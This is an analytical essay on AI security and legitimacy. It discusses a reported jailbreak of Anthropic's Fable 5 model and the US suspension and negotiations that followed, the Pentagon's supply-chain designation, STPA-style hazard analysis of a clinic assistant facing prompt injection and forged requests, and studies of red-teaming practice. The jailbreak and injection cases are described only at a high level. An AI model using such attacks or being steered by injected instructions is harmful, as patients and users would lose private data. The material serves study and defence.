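That is right about what a system can do. The Ninth Circuit's decision did not change which computer sends what to Amazon, and a behavior can still harm people when the vendor refuses to call it a vulnerability. Testers should report such capabilities whatever their legal status.

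A tester can't tell which of a system's capabilities are breaches without knowing who may authorise what. In March 2026 Judge Chesney treated Comet's assistant as the instrument of a likely intrusion, but in August the appeals court treated it as a customer's shopping aid. The engineer can reply that Chesney was mistaken. Even so, the courts disagreed about who was acting when Comet ran, not about how it worked, and further testing of the software would not have settled that.

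Legal decisions also change how systems are built. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their tools visit. A company that follows this advice will keep the agent in the user's browser, next to her logins and saved passwords, where a successful prompt injection can reach different things than it could on the company's servers. The advice reduces the company's legal exposure, but not necessarily the user's. Similarly, a developer who cannot lawfully test an image model for child abuse material knows less about the model than a developer with permission, and will probably release a worse one.

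## Who has the authority to call a system secure or legitimate?

A test can show that a system meets a security requirement, but not that whoever chose the requirement had any right to impose it on the people affected. Whether they had that right is a question of legitimacy, which has two senses. Power is legitimate in the normative sense if the people who hold it are entitled to use it as they do, and in the sociological sense if the people subject to it believe the holders are entitled to do so. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the sociological sense, following the political theorist David Beetham.

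People can consider power legitimate even when nobody has a right to it. Abiri cites a survey in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which respondents thought policies more legitimate when the government had given them legal form. This held even for online censorship, and even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. The responses are evidence of sociological legitimacy, but they don't show that the government had a right to censor the respondents.

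Security differs from legitimacy in both senses. For the facial recognition cameras in the city square, the security requirement might be that nobody outside the police can access the recordings.

| Case | Origin and use of the cameras | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and legitimate | The city council approves them after public hearings, only for finding wanted robbers, and a court reviews the searches. | They can't reach the recordings. |
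| Secure but illegitimate | The police install them secretly to list protesters. | They can't reach the recordings. |
| Legitimate but insecure | The council approves them on the same terms as in the first case. | Anyone can download the recordings with the factory password. |
| Neither | The police install them secretly to list protesters. | Anyone can download the recordings with the factory password. |

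The table uses "legitimate" in the normative sense, which is separate from whether residents accept the cameras. Residents might welcome secret cameras after a series of robberies, or distrust cameras that the council had properly approved. Changing the password would keep strangers away from the recordings, but it would not help a protester whose name is on the police's list.

### Reasons, authorship and answerability

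Abiri argues that people recognise power as rightful when it appears reasoned, authored and answerable. They need reasons they can understand. If nobody can explain each of a model's outputs, its operator can publish what the system is for and what it will not do, and send a plainly worded letter when a decision has serious consequences. The rules also need an identifiable author that people already accept as speaking for them, such as a legislature. Finally, people need to be able to have a decision reviewed by someone impartial, by a known date, with a remedy if it was wrong.

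Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, shows why Abiri treats authorship as a separate condition. The Board publishes reasons and hears appeals. He argues that this can make Meta's moderation more acceptable, but can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. He also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes rules and holds consultations that change little.

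Even genuine versions of the three conditions are not enough for normative legitimacy. An elected parliament could pass a law against a minority, explain it clearly and let people appeal, and every appeal court could apply the unjust law correctly. The conditions don't guarantee sociological legitimacy either, since people may reject a decision because they hate its result. Abiri says that law can't manufacture trust and can only create conditions in which people may come to recognise authority.

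Another difficulty is that a community's decision may affect people outside it. Abiri suggests that national or municipal bodies could write rules for models used worldwide, and that other places could add their own. That might work for rules about what a model says, but it helps little if one country can switch the model off everywhere.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

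On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report of a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon had run its tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

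At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export control law to suspend all access by foreign nationals. The ban covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had orally described one narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass.

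David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the fullest official explanation the next day in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Anonymous officials gave Axios a broader reason. They said they did not regard other models as national security threats, because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. They added that any model at that level would have to go through the administration before release, so that the government could first strengthen its defences.

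That is a better argument than the jailbreak alone, because a small gap in the safeguards matters more if the model behind them is unusually good at attacking computers. Nolan reports that Semafor also cited unnamed sources for a more alarming reason, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The suspicion remains unconfirmed. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

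On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Restoring the less restricted model first suggests that officials cared at least as much about who could use the models as about the safeguards. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added its new classifier to Fable. By Anthropic's own measurement, the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

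In addition to making a repair, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of "future models", according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters saw (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). One person familiar with the matter had already described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at first. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default.

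### Which disagreements more testing could resolve

The two sides disagreed about facts, about how much risk to accept and about who should decide.

| Question | Government's side | Anthropic's side | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did the jailbreak help an attacker? | It exposed parts of a model that threatens national security. | It gave nothing that weaker models lack. | More testing |
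| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. | The company got 90 minutes and no details of the threat. | Records of the calls |
| How much risk is tolerable? | A model this capable should wait until defences are ready. | Every model has narrow jailbreaks, so one is no reason for a recall. | A judgement about values |
| Who may decide? | The administration, before release. | The government, but through a process set out in statute. | Law and politics |

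On the first question, the public evidence mostly favours Anthropic. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. She called the government's response "way out of line" with the report. But Anthropic had given her the report, and the tests of other models are also Anthropic's.

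Anthropic's account also changed. It first described the technique as finding minor vulnerabilities. In its 30 June post, the company added that in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, although every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration.

That comparison is incomplete, because a task that every model can do can't show whether the jailbreak unlocks abilities that only Mythos has. Testers could instead collect 100 tasks that Mythos 5 completes and weaker models fail, then try them on the original version of Fable using Amazon's technique. If Fable completed none, the rule of three would put its success rate on such tasks below about 3%, and officials would have little reason to fear this jailbreak. If it completed 40, Anthropic's argument would fail.

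The government may have such evidence. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order.

Testing can't determine whether Amodei refused a reasonable request. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get the model withdrawn, while an Anthropic source said the 90-minute demand came at 1 p.m. without further details. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials may have thought they had explained the problem while the company thought they hadn't.

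Better tests also would not settle how much risk to accept, because people who agree on the odds and the stakes can still weigh a disaster differently. As an invented example, suppose both sides agreed that leaving Fable on for another month carried a one-in-1,000 chance of a cyberattack costing $10 billion, and that the model was worth $50 million a month to its users. The expected loss is $10 million, so someone who compares averages would leave the model on, but someone who counts a disaster ten times as heavily as an ordinary loss would treat that loss as $100 million and switch it off.

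Anthropic probably overstated the government's position when it said that the government's standard would halt all new releases by every leading company. The officials who spoke to Axios applied the standard only to models at the level of Mythos. But they did not publish a way to measure that level, so other companies could only guess whether their next model would reach it.

The two sides disagreed less about who may decide than the quarrel suggests. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects that this decision did not follow a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. Judged by Abiri's conditions, the order had an identifiable author, a department of an elected government. But the public learned the reasons for the order from social media posts and anonymous officials, and Anthropic got its models back through private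 negotiation rather than an independent review.

The government can fairly say that publishing the details of a jailbreak would help attackers, and that an emergency may not allow time for a hearing. A fire officer can clear a building first and explain later. But the government can keep the details from the public and still share them with the company or a judge, and the need for speed doesn't explain why there was still no independent review two weeks later.

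The ban also fitted the stated threat poorly, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a Canadian engineer at Anthropic. Jimmy Goodrich, an expert at the University of California, called the order "not well thought-out" because it stopped Canadian and British employees from doing research, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

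For users abroad, the order was a security failure, since availability is one of the three parts of security. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable before it disappeared. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe concluded that when others control infrastructure, they can shut it off. American officials were trying to make computer systems harder to attack, but their order made Fable less dependable for people abroad, who could not vote them out of office.

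### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The government had already called Anthropic a security risk earlier in the year, but at that time the Defense Department thought Anthropic restricted too much, whereas in June the government thought the company's safeguards restricted too little.

The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. In September, the department demanded the model for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's later court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company gave up all but two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

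In early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The department saw a risk that a supplier could stop its software from doing something the military wanted. Anthropic took "supply-chain risk" to mean hostile interference, such as a foreign state hiding a fault in a product, and did not think that openly enforcing two contract terms qualified. In terms of Baldwin's questions about security, the department wanted to protect its operations from the supplier's limits, while those limits would have protected, among others, Americans whom the department might want to watch.

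Courts have now ruled both ways, partly because the two statutes define the risk differently.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
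| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The D.C. Circuit's decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The statute covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that the neighbouring words limited the last phrase to hostile acts. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was itself manipulation, whatever the reason for it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor whose restrictions it disliked, even if they were lawful and applied in good faith.

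By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited Claude's past refusals of government requests, which Anthropic had since resolved.

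Experts can test whether a supplier can alter software remotely, or how often a model refuses military tasks. But nearly every software company trains, updates or can cut off its product, so a definition that covers these abilities does little to help a buyer identify dangerous suppliers. National Law Review points out that, on the court's reading, the government could designate a company merely because it can suspend customers who don't pay.

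The majority still has a real concern, since people who depend on a system can lose it through a supplier's honest policy as well as through sabotage. European politicians raised a similar concern in June about depending on the United States. The usual remedy is to buy elsewhere. Here the department also barred its contractors from using Claude on department work, a heavier penalty than losing a contract, although the court accepted Hegseth's finding that nothing milder was reasonably available.

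The department can also argue that nobody elected Anthropic to decide what the military may lawfully do. That is a good objection to a company writing rules for the whole armed forces, but a weaker one to a company refusing to supply one kind of service, especially if the law on AI surveillance has gaps. "All lawful uses" then lets the department do anything lawmakers have not yet forbidden.

The dispute is still open. The California court made its injunction permanent, but the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would rehear the case,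 because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### Developers, governments, auditors and publics

Developers know their models best and can usually act fastest. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on Fable's safeguards in the month before the launch, and deliberately blocked many requests that it thought were harmless. Its main weakness as a judge is that it was assessing its own product. A developer earns money from a release and also writes the threat model it uses to declare that release secure. Publishing its reasons helps outsiders check them but, as with Meta's Oversight Board, does not justify letting the company make the final decision.

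Governments answer to voters, can bind every company at once and may know of threats that companies can't see. But they can also use security powers for purposes other than security, and secrecy makes this hard to detect. The California judge found that the March designation punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection, so the charge remains contested. The government is also a customer, and a department that wants fewer restrictions on its own use of a model is badly placed to judge those restrictions neutrally.

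Independent auditors neither make nor buy the model, but they can establish facts about it. Their findings are most useful where the parties dispute what a jailbreak can do. Their main weakness is that technical skill doesn't give them the authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. They also have to be independent in practice, which an outsider may not be. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) points out that Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, hosts its models and sells competing ones. The suspension could have cost Amazon money as an investor and helped it as a competitor, so its motives are hard to infer from its interests, but those interests are a good reason to have someone else repeat its tests.

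Affected publics bear the consequences, which gives them a claim that the others lack. Abiri proposes that they help write the rules for powerful models through legislatures, agencies and representative panels of citizens who hear balanced evidence. The institution in charge would have to adopt their recommendations or explain why not. The main weakness is that it is hard to decide who belongs to the public. Robbery victims and protesters may want different things from the same cameras, and a panel of Americans would not represent a British hospital. Panels are also far too slow to respond to a newly reported jailbreak.

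These strengths suit different parts of the decision. A legislature could set the tolerable level of risk in advance, after hearing from the people affected, and auditors could measure whether a model exceeds it. Officials could suspend a model at once in an emergency, but the suspension would lapse after a few days unless they gave their evidence to a court, in private if necessary. Under this rule, Anthropic could have challenged the claim about Fable's abilities in June, and the government could have shown a judge the evidence it withheld from the public.

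Anthropic also wants statutory rules, partly out of self-interest. A company that already has large safety teams can easily comply with rules that would burden a smaller rival, and Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fears about AI to shape regulation in its own favour. The answer is to let its rivals and critics help write the rules, since the lack of a settled process left them uncertain too.

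An American court could do little for the British hospitals. Their patients can complain to an MP, but an MP has no vote in Congress and probably no standing before an American judge. Until governments agree on something better, a foreign hospital that relies on an American model needs a second supplier, or staff who can still do the work without a model.

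## Methods for assessing a system together with the people around it

A hospital that wants to know whether its staff could manage without an AI model has to examine the staff as well as the software. Safety engineers and social scientists have methods for doing this. Some trace a possible loss back to its causes among people and machines, some reveal conflicts between stakeholders, and some study the testers.

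### Tracing a loss to its causes

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from Leveson's theory that accidents come from interactions among working parts. Engineers use it in aviation and for self-driving cars. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) describe STPA's four steps and adapt them to AI after trying them on three systems: an early-warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

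William Young and Leveson developed a security version, STPA-Sec. It follows similar steps but concentrates on controlling vulnerabilities rather than avoiding particular threats, according to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020). One measure may then address several threats. For example, preventing the clinic's assistant from sending records to unknown addresses guards against a blackmailer, a jealous former partner and a typing error, without anyone having to list all three in advance.

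The analysts start by naming the losses they want to prevent. A loss is a violation of something a stakeholder values, and a hazard is a state of the system that could lead to one. The analysts also draw a boundary around the parts that their organisation can control. A company repairing a roof can put a fence along its edge, for example, but can't put one on the neighbour's roof. For the clinic, a short list might look like this:

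| Loss | Hazard that could lead to it |
|---|---|
| L1. Someone outside a patient's care learns about her health or appointments. | H1. The assistant writes to an address that isn't hers. |
| L2. A patient misses treatment. | H2. The calendar contains a change she didn't ask for. |
| L3. The insurer rejects a genuine claim. | H3. A request for documents waits unread. |

Rismani and colleagues recommend identifying losses by consulting published lists of AI harms, industry rules and the people affected. Their own lists include a doctor's loss of reputation and an artist's loss of creativity, which a traditional analysis of injuries and property damage would leave out.

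Next, the analysts draw who controls what. A controller is a person, organisation or program that makes decisions about something else. It acts through control actions and learns from feedback, and it relies on a *process model*, its picture of what is going on. The drawing for the clinic, written as a table, might be:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
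| Clinic manager | Receptionist | Sets duties and working hours | Complaints, length of the queue |
| Clinic manager | Vendor | Agrees the contract | Invoices, notices of changes |
| Vendor | Assistant | Updates it and adds tools | Error reports |
| Receptionist | Assistant | Approves or rejects its proposals | Its queue of proposals |
| Assistant | Calendar and outgoing email | Moves appointments, sends replies | Calendar entries, bounced emails |

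The patient is missing from the first column because she can ask for things but can't make the clinic's system do them. She may be the only person who would notice a forged request, and nothing in the feedback column guarantees the clinic will hear from her in time.

Rismani and colleagues found that AI components don't have a fixed place in such a drawing. The sepsis warning advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to act on every alarm, the warning controls them. Similarly, the receptionist formally controls the assistant, but the assistant has considerable control over her working day if the manager judges her by how fast she clears its queue.

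The analysts then ask how each control action could be unsafe. An action may be missing, wrongly given, or badly timed, or it may last too long or not long enough.

| Problem | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The receptionist doesn't phone the patient when an email asks the clinic to use a new address. | H1 |
| Wrongly given | The assistant sends appointment details to someone impersonating the patient. | H1 |
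| Badly timed | The assistant releases the old appointment before the patient has confirmed the new one. | H2 |
| Wrong duration | The assistant keeps treating a conversation as verified after the sender's address has changed. | H1 |

Finally, they trace the causes of each unsafe action. The receptionist's routine could explain the missing phone call. The assistant puts changes of address in the same queue as ordinary bookings, and she clears the queue between calls. Almost every change is genuine, and a forged one may cause no complaint for weeks because the patient doesn't know that her messages are going elsewhere. The receptionist therefore never learns that skipping the call did any harm. She may also believe that the assistant has already checked the sender, even though nobody told her so, which would make her process model wrong.

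The contract could also be the cause. Suppose it lets the vendor add features without notice, and the vendor gives the assistant a tool for updating contact details because other customers wanted one. Changes of address no longer reach the receptionist, so she doesn't phone to check them, even though the tool works and she is following her instructions. Rismani and colleagues saw this pattern often enough to add a separate class of cause to the method, for cases where an update, retraining or wider use outpaces the existing safeguards.

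There may also be a technical cause, such as the model treating a request to change an address as a spelling correction. Testing the model could reveal this cause if the testers thought to include such requests, but it would not reveal anything about the queue or the contract.

Each cause needs a different fix from a different party. The manager can move address changes into a separate queue and give the receptionist time to phone. The contract can require that the clinic be told about new tools and that they stay switched off until it agrees. The vendor can make the assistant send a warning to the old address whenever an address changes, so the patient can object. That warning would also help against causes nobody has thought of.

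### Turning requirements into enforced rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) connects STPA to rules that separate software can enforce, since a written requirement doesn't stop an agent from breaking it. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes, with tools to list events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, without any attacker involved, mentions the treatment in an email to the user's colleague.

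Doshi and colleagues begin with everyone the agent affects, including colleagues who never use it. They list what each person values and turn each value into a loss, so that privacy becomes a leak and timely communication becomes a late notice. From the losses they derive two requirements. Emails about a changed event must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone attending about the change. They then divide the agent's possible actions among four kinds of rule, which would also suit the clinic:

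| Rule | Calendar agent | Clinic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Sending private data to people not entitled to it | Sending records to an address not on file |
| Require | One notice to each person attending after every change | A warning to the old address after every change of address |
| Allow without asking | The first notice after a change | Confirming an appointment to the address on file |
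| Ask a person | Including private information in an email | Accepting a new address |

The user then has to confirm only actions that could cause a real loss, which should reduce the approval fatigue Anthropic found among users of its coding agent.

Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outsider's inbox when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. With the rules in place, the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify everyone.

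This is a stronger kind of evidence than a low attack success rate, but it applies only to a small logical description of an agent. The software that would intercept a real agent's actions had not yet been built. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, since a rule against sending private data won't protect a medical appointment labeled "public". Doshi and colleagues want toolmakers to supply the labels, and they accept that in an open market someone would have to verify that the labels can be trusted.

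### When one stakeholder's requirement is another's loss

In the calendar example, Doshi and colleagues include a step where someone decides which losses are important enough to prevent. This causes little trouble there, because neither the user nor his colleague needs the email to include the diagnosis. STPA also comes from fields where, as Rismani and colleagues point out, people agree on what is unsafe. Everyone wants to prevent a plane crash, for example, but the people affected by the clinic's assistant want incompatible things.

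The computer scientists Seda Gürses and Thomas Santen designed multilateral security requirements analysis for systems whose stakeholders have conflicting interests. It assumes that every stakeholder has security interests, which may include protection from the system's owner, whereas a conventional analysis starts with the owner's assets and treats outsiders as possible attackers. The analysts collect each stakeholder's requirements, identify and negotiate over the ones that conflict, and record which were overruled.

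A small conflict table for the clinic might contain these entries:

| Requirement | Conflicting requirement | What design can do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient: the receptionist shouldn't read clinical details. | Receptionist: she must be able to book the right kind of appointment. | Remove the conflict by showing her only the type and urgency of the appointment. |
| Clinic: there must be a record of who approved each change of address. | Receptionist: the manager shouldn't use the assistant to monitor her speed. | Reduce it by sealing the record unless someone reports a breach. |
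| Vendor: it must keep examples of attacks to protect other clinics. | Patient: the vendor shouldn't keep messages about her. | Reduce it by deleting names and medical details first. |
| Insurer: it must read the therapy notes behind a claim. | Patient: nobody outside her care may read them. | Nothing that satisfies both. |

No system can fully satisfy both sides in the last conflict, because it must either show the notes to somebody outside the patient's care or keep them from the insurer. The clinic could ask an independent doctor to read the notes and tell the insurer only whether they support the claim. That may be the best compromise, but the doctor is also outside the patient's care, and the insurer would have to rely on someone else's reading.

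If the parties settle on the independent doctor, the clinic should record that it overruled the patient's requirement and that the insurer gave up direct access, along with who made the decision and why. It should also record what would reopen the matter, such as a leak from the doctor's office. This record prevents the clinic from later describing the assistant as secure for everyone and gives the patient a specific decision to challenge, though it doesn't make the outcome fair.

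The work of comparing requirements grows quickly with the number of stakeholders. If the clinic, patient, receptionist, insurer, vendor and model provider each have five requirements, there are 30 requirements and 375 pairs from different stakeholders. An analyst who spends two minutes on each pair needs 12.5 hours before any negotiation starts. The real figure would be lower because many pairs obviously don't conflict, but checking pairs would miss some conflicts among three requirements that are compatible two at a time.

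### Measuring at three layers

Once the clinic knows what it wants to protect and for whom, it needs measurements. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sort evaluations into three layers according to what they examine. The authors, who all worked at Google DeepMind, use misinformation as an example. Testers can measure how often a system makes false statements (capability), whether people believe them (human interaction), and whether trust in shared sources of information declines (systemic impact). Although the framework is about safety in general, it also works for security:

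| Layer | What it examines | A measurement for the clinic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI system and its technical parts | How often a hidden instruction makes the assistant reveal a record | Whether anyone would notice in time |
| Human interaction | People using the system in their own setting | How often the receptionist catches a forged request on a busy morning | Effects beyond the clinic |
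| Systemic impact | Institutions, the economy and society | How many clinics one email could compromise, or whether patients stop writing about sensitive problems | Which part of the system to repair |

Researchers can work on all three layers at once, and some methods span two of them. Counting successful attacks measures a capability. Recording how much difficulty the attacker had also provides some information about human interaction, such as whether an attack takes two minutes or two days, which should matter to a clinic.

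Multiplying the miss rates of two layers tested separately can understate how many attacks get past both. Suppose the assistant accepts 10% of forged emails, and the receptionist catches 80% of all the forged emails in a separate test. If she also caught 80% of the forged emails that the assistant accepted, 2% would get past both. But if she caught only 5% of them, 9.5% would get through. In Anthropic's permission study, people caught about 5% of the classifier's misses. The clinic therefore needs to measure how well she does on the forged emails that the assistant accepts.

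Weidinger and colleagues also collected the generative AI evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most examined capabilities, and few looked at human interaction or systemic impact. Three quarters were about text. They found 83 evaluations of how systems represent social groups, but few of information and safety harms, such as leaks of private data. The survey covered social and ethical risks, so it doesn't show how security testers divided their time.

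They published the collection as an open repository for others to use and extend. Some later security research belongs to the neglected layers, including the permission study, which tested people as well as software. Recent interviews with people who build tests suggest that much of the work on language models still covers only the capability layer.

### Who does the red teaming

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of adversarial prompts for testing language models. They found 107 suitable people through public datasets and papers, invited 76, and stopped when new interviews added little. The participants worked in eight countries. Fifteen were PhD students, only three worked in industry, and all had a background in computer science.

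The sample probably reflects academic research more than the work of teams inside large AI companies. It also excluded work on security exploits and code generation, so its findings apply better to tests for harmful answers than to attacks on agents with tools.

Twenty participants saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and measured success by how many attacks they found and how varied these were. The other two saw it as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen of the 22 worked only on single prompts rather than conversations. This could miss many vulnerabilities, since Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite work by Singhania and others in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English.

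Ten participants reused existing datasets and usually kept the original harm categories. One chose mostly illegal requests because he thought them more important than fake news about celebrities. Another, working abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his own country was different. Several had worked with experts from other fields on other projects, but none had done so for red teaming. Participants often didn't specify who was at risk, since they tended to imagine a general user rather than, say, a child or an elderly patient.

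A participant also complained that one popular dataset, BeaverTails, contained many rewordings of the same harmful request, which affects the attack success rate. Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts, of which 80 reword a single request and 20 are all different. A model that refuses the 80 and answers the 20 has an attack success rate of 20%, but it fails on 20 of the 21 distinct requests, or about 95%. To interpret the attack success rate, someone has to decide which prompts count as different.

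In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues at Microsoft Research ask who makes such decisions and under what conditions. They draw on research about content moderation, which involves removing harmful posts from social media. Platforms at first relied on their own engineers' sense of what was harmful, and often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. Gillespie and colleagues fear that AI companies will repeat this if small internal teams decide what to test for.

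Some red-teamers are salaried employees, who may have job security but can't always refuse a task or speak publicly about what they find. Others volunteer or work for outside contractors, often overseas and with weaker protection. The job can require them to spend days thinking like a terrorist or a child abuser. Content moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder from comparable exposure, and red-teamers may also feel guilty about the role they have to play. Gillespie and colleagues admit that there is little research on red-teamers, so the size of the problem is unknown.

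These conditions probably affect the results as well as the workers. A company should let testers avoid distressing subjects, but those subjects may then get little testing unless the company tracks the gaps. A tester bound by a confidentiality agreement can't warn other companies about a flaw that their products may share.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six red-teaming exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a group of models at a hackers' conference. Who was on the team influenced what it found. Crowds with little time tended to focus on risks where harmful answers were easy to get, while experts explored harder ones in more detail. Examples of the harmful behaviour found were published for only three of the six exercises. For one of these, Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks.

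Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions to settle before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. The questions cover what threat the exercise addresses, how much risk is acceptable, who is on the team and what blind spots they may share, whether their resources match a real attacker's, and who has to fix what they find. With the answers, readers could tell whether a difference in results between two exercises came from the models or the testers.

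### Two thousand volunteers at DEF CON

The largest of the six exercises took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. Over 2,000 volunteers tried to make leading language models produce harmful content. The organisers removed technical barriers so that people who couldn't program, including children, could take part. Gillespie and colleagues think the event showed that public red teaming can include a wider range of people than most company teams do.

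It is much less clear that the event changed the models. The organisers had to negotiate access with the companies. What happened to the volunteers' findings depended on the companies' goodwill, and the volunteers had no say over which flaws the companies repaired or whether a model with unrepaired flaws stayed on sale. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems found by red teams in general have been fixed. The event did change who could take part in testing, and it gave policymakers a prominent example.

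Having many participants also helps security testing less than it might seem. Feffer and colleagues count the event among those where limited time pushed people towards easy targets. Two thousand people who each spend a short time on familiar tricks may discover less than a group of ten who spend a month on one difficult system. Large groups are more useful when the tests need varied experience, for example to find out which forged messages would convince patients who speak different languages.

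### Do these methods find what model tests miss?

These methods can find problems that model tests cannot, such as a contract that lets the vendor switch off the receptionist's check. A clinic would want to know how many serious problems they find that it would otherwise have missed, and at what cost. No published study appears to answer this by applying both STPA and model tests to the same AI system and counting the results, and the existing comparisons are less direct.

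*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) comes closest to a fair comparison. In the experiment, 21 students applied STPA and two older techniques, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis, to the control of train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The older techniques mostly look for failures of individual components. STPA covered a wider range of software safety requirements, but took longer for people with little or no experience. The experiment didn't involve AI systems or attackers, and students may not behave like professional analysts.

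*An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) makes a smaller comparison for security. It analyses software updates for cars and compares the results with an earlier analysis that started from threats. All ten attack methods in the earlier analysis matched at least one cause on the paper's list, which suggests that the method didn't overlook much that a threat-based team had found. But ten is a small sample. Even if it were drawn at random from all possible attacks, the method could be missing about a quarter of them (at 95% confidence, since 0.74^10 is roughly 0.05). The authors also judged the matches themselves.

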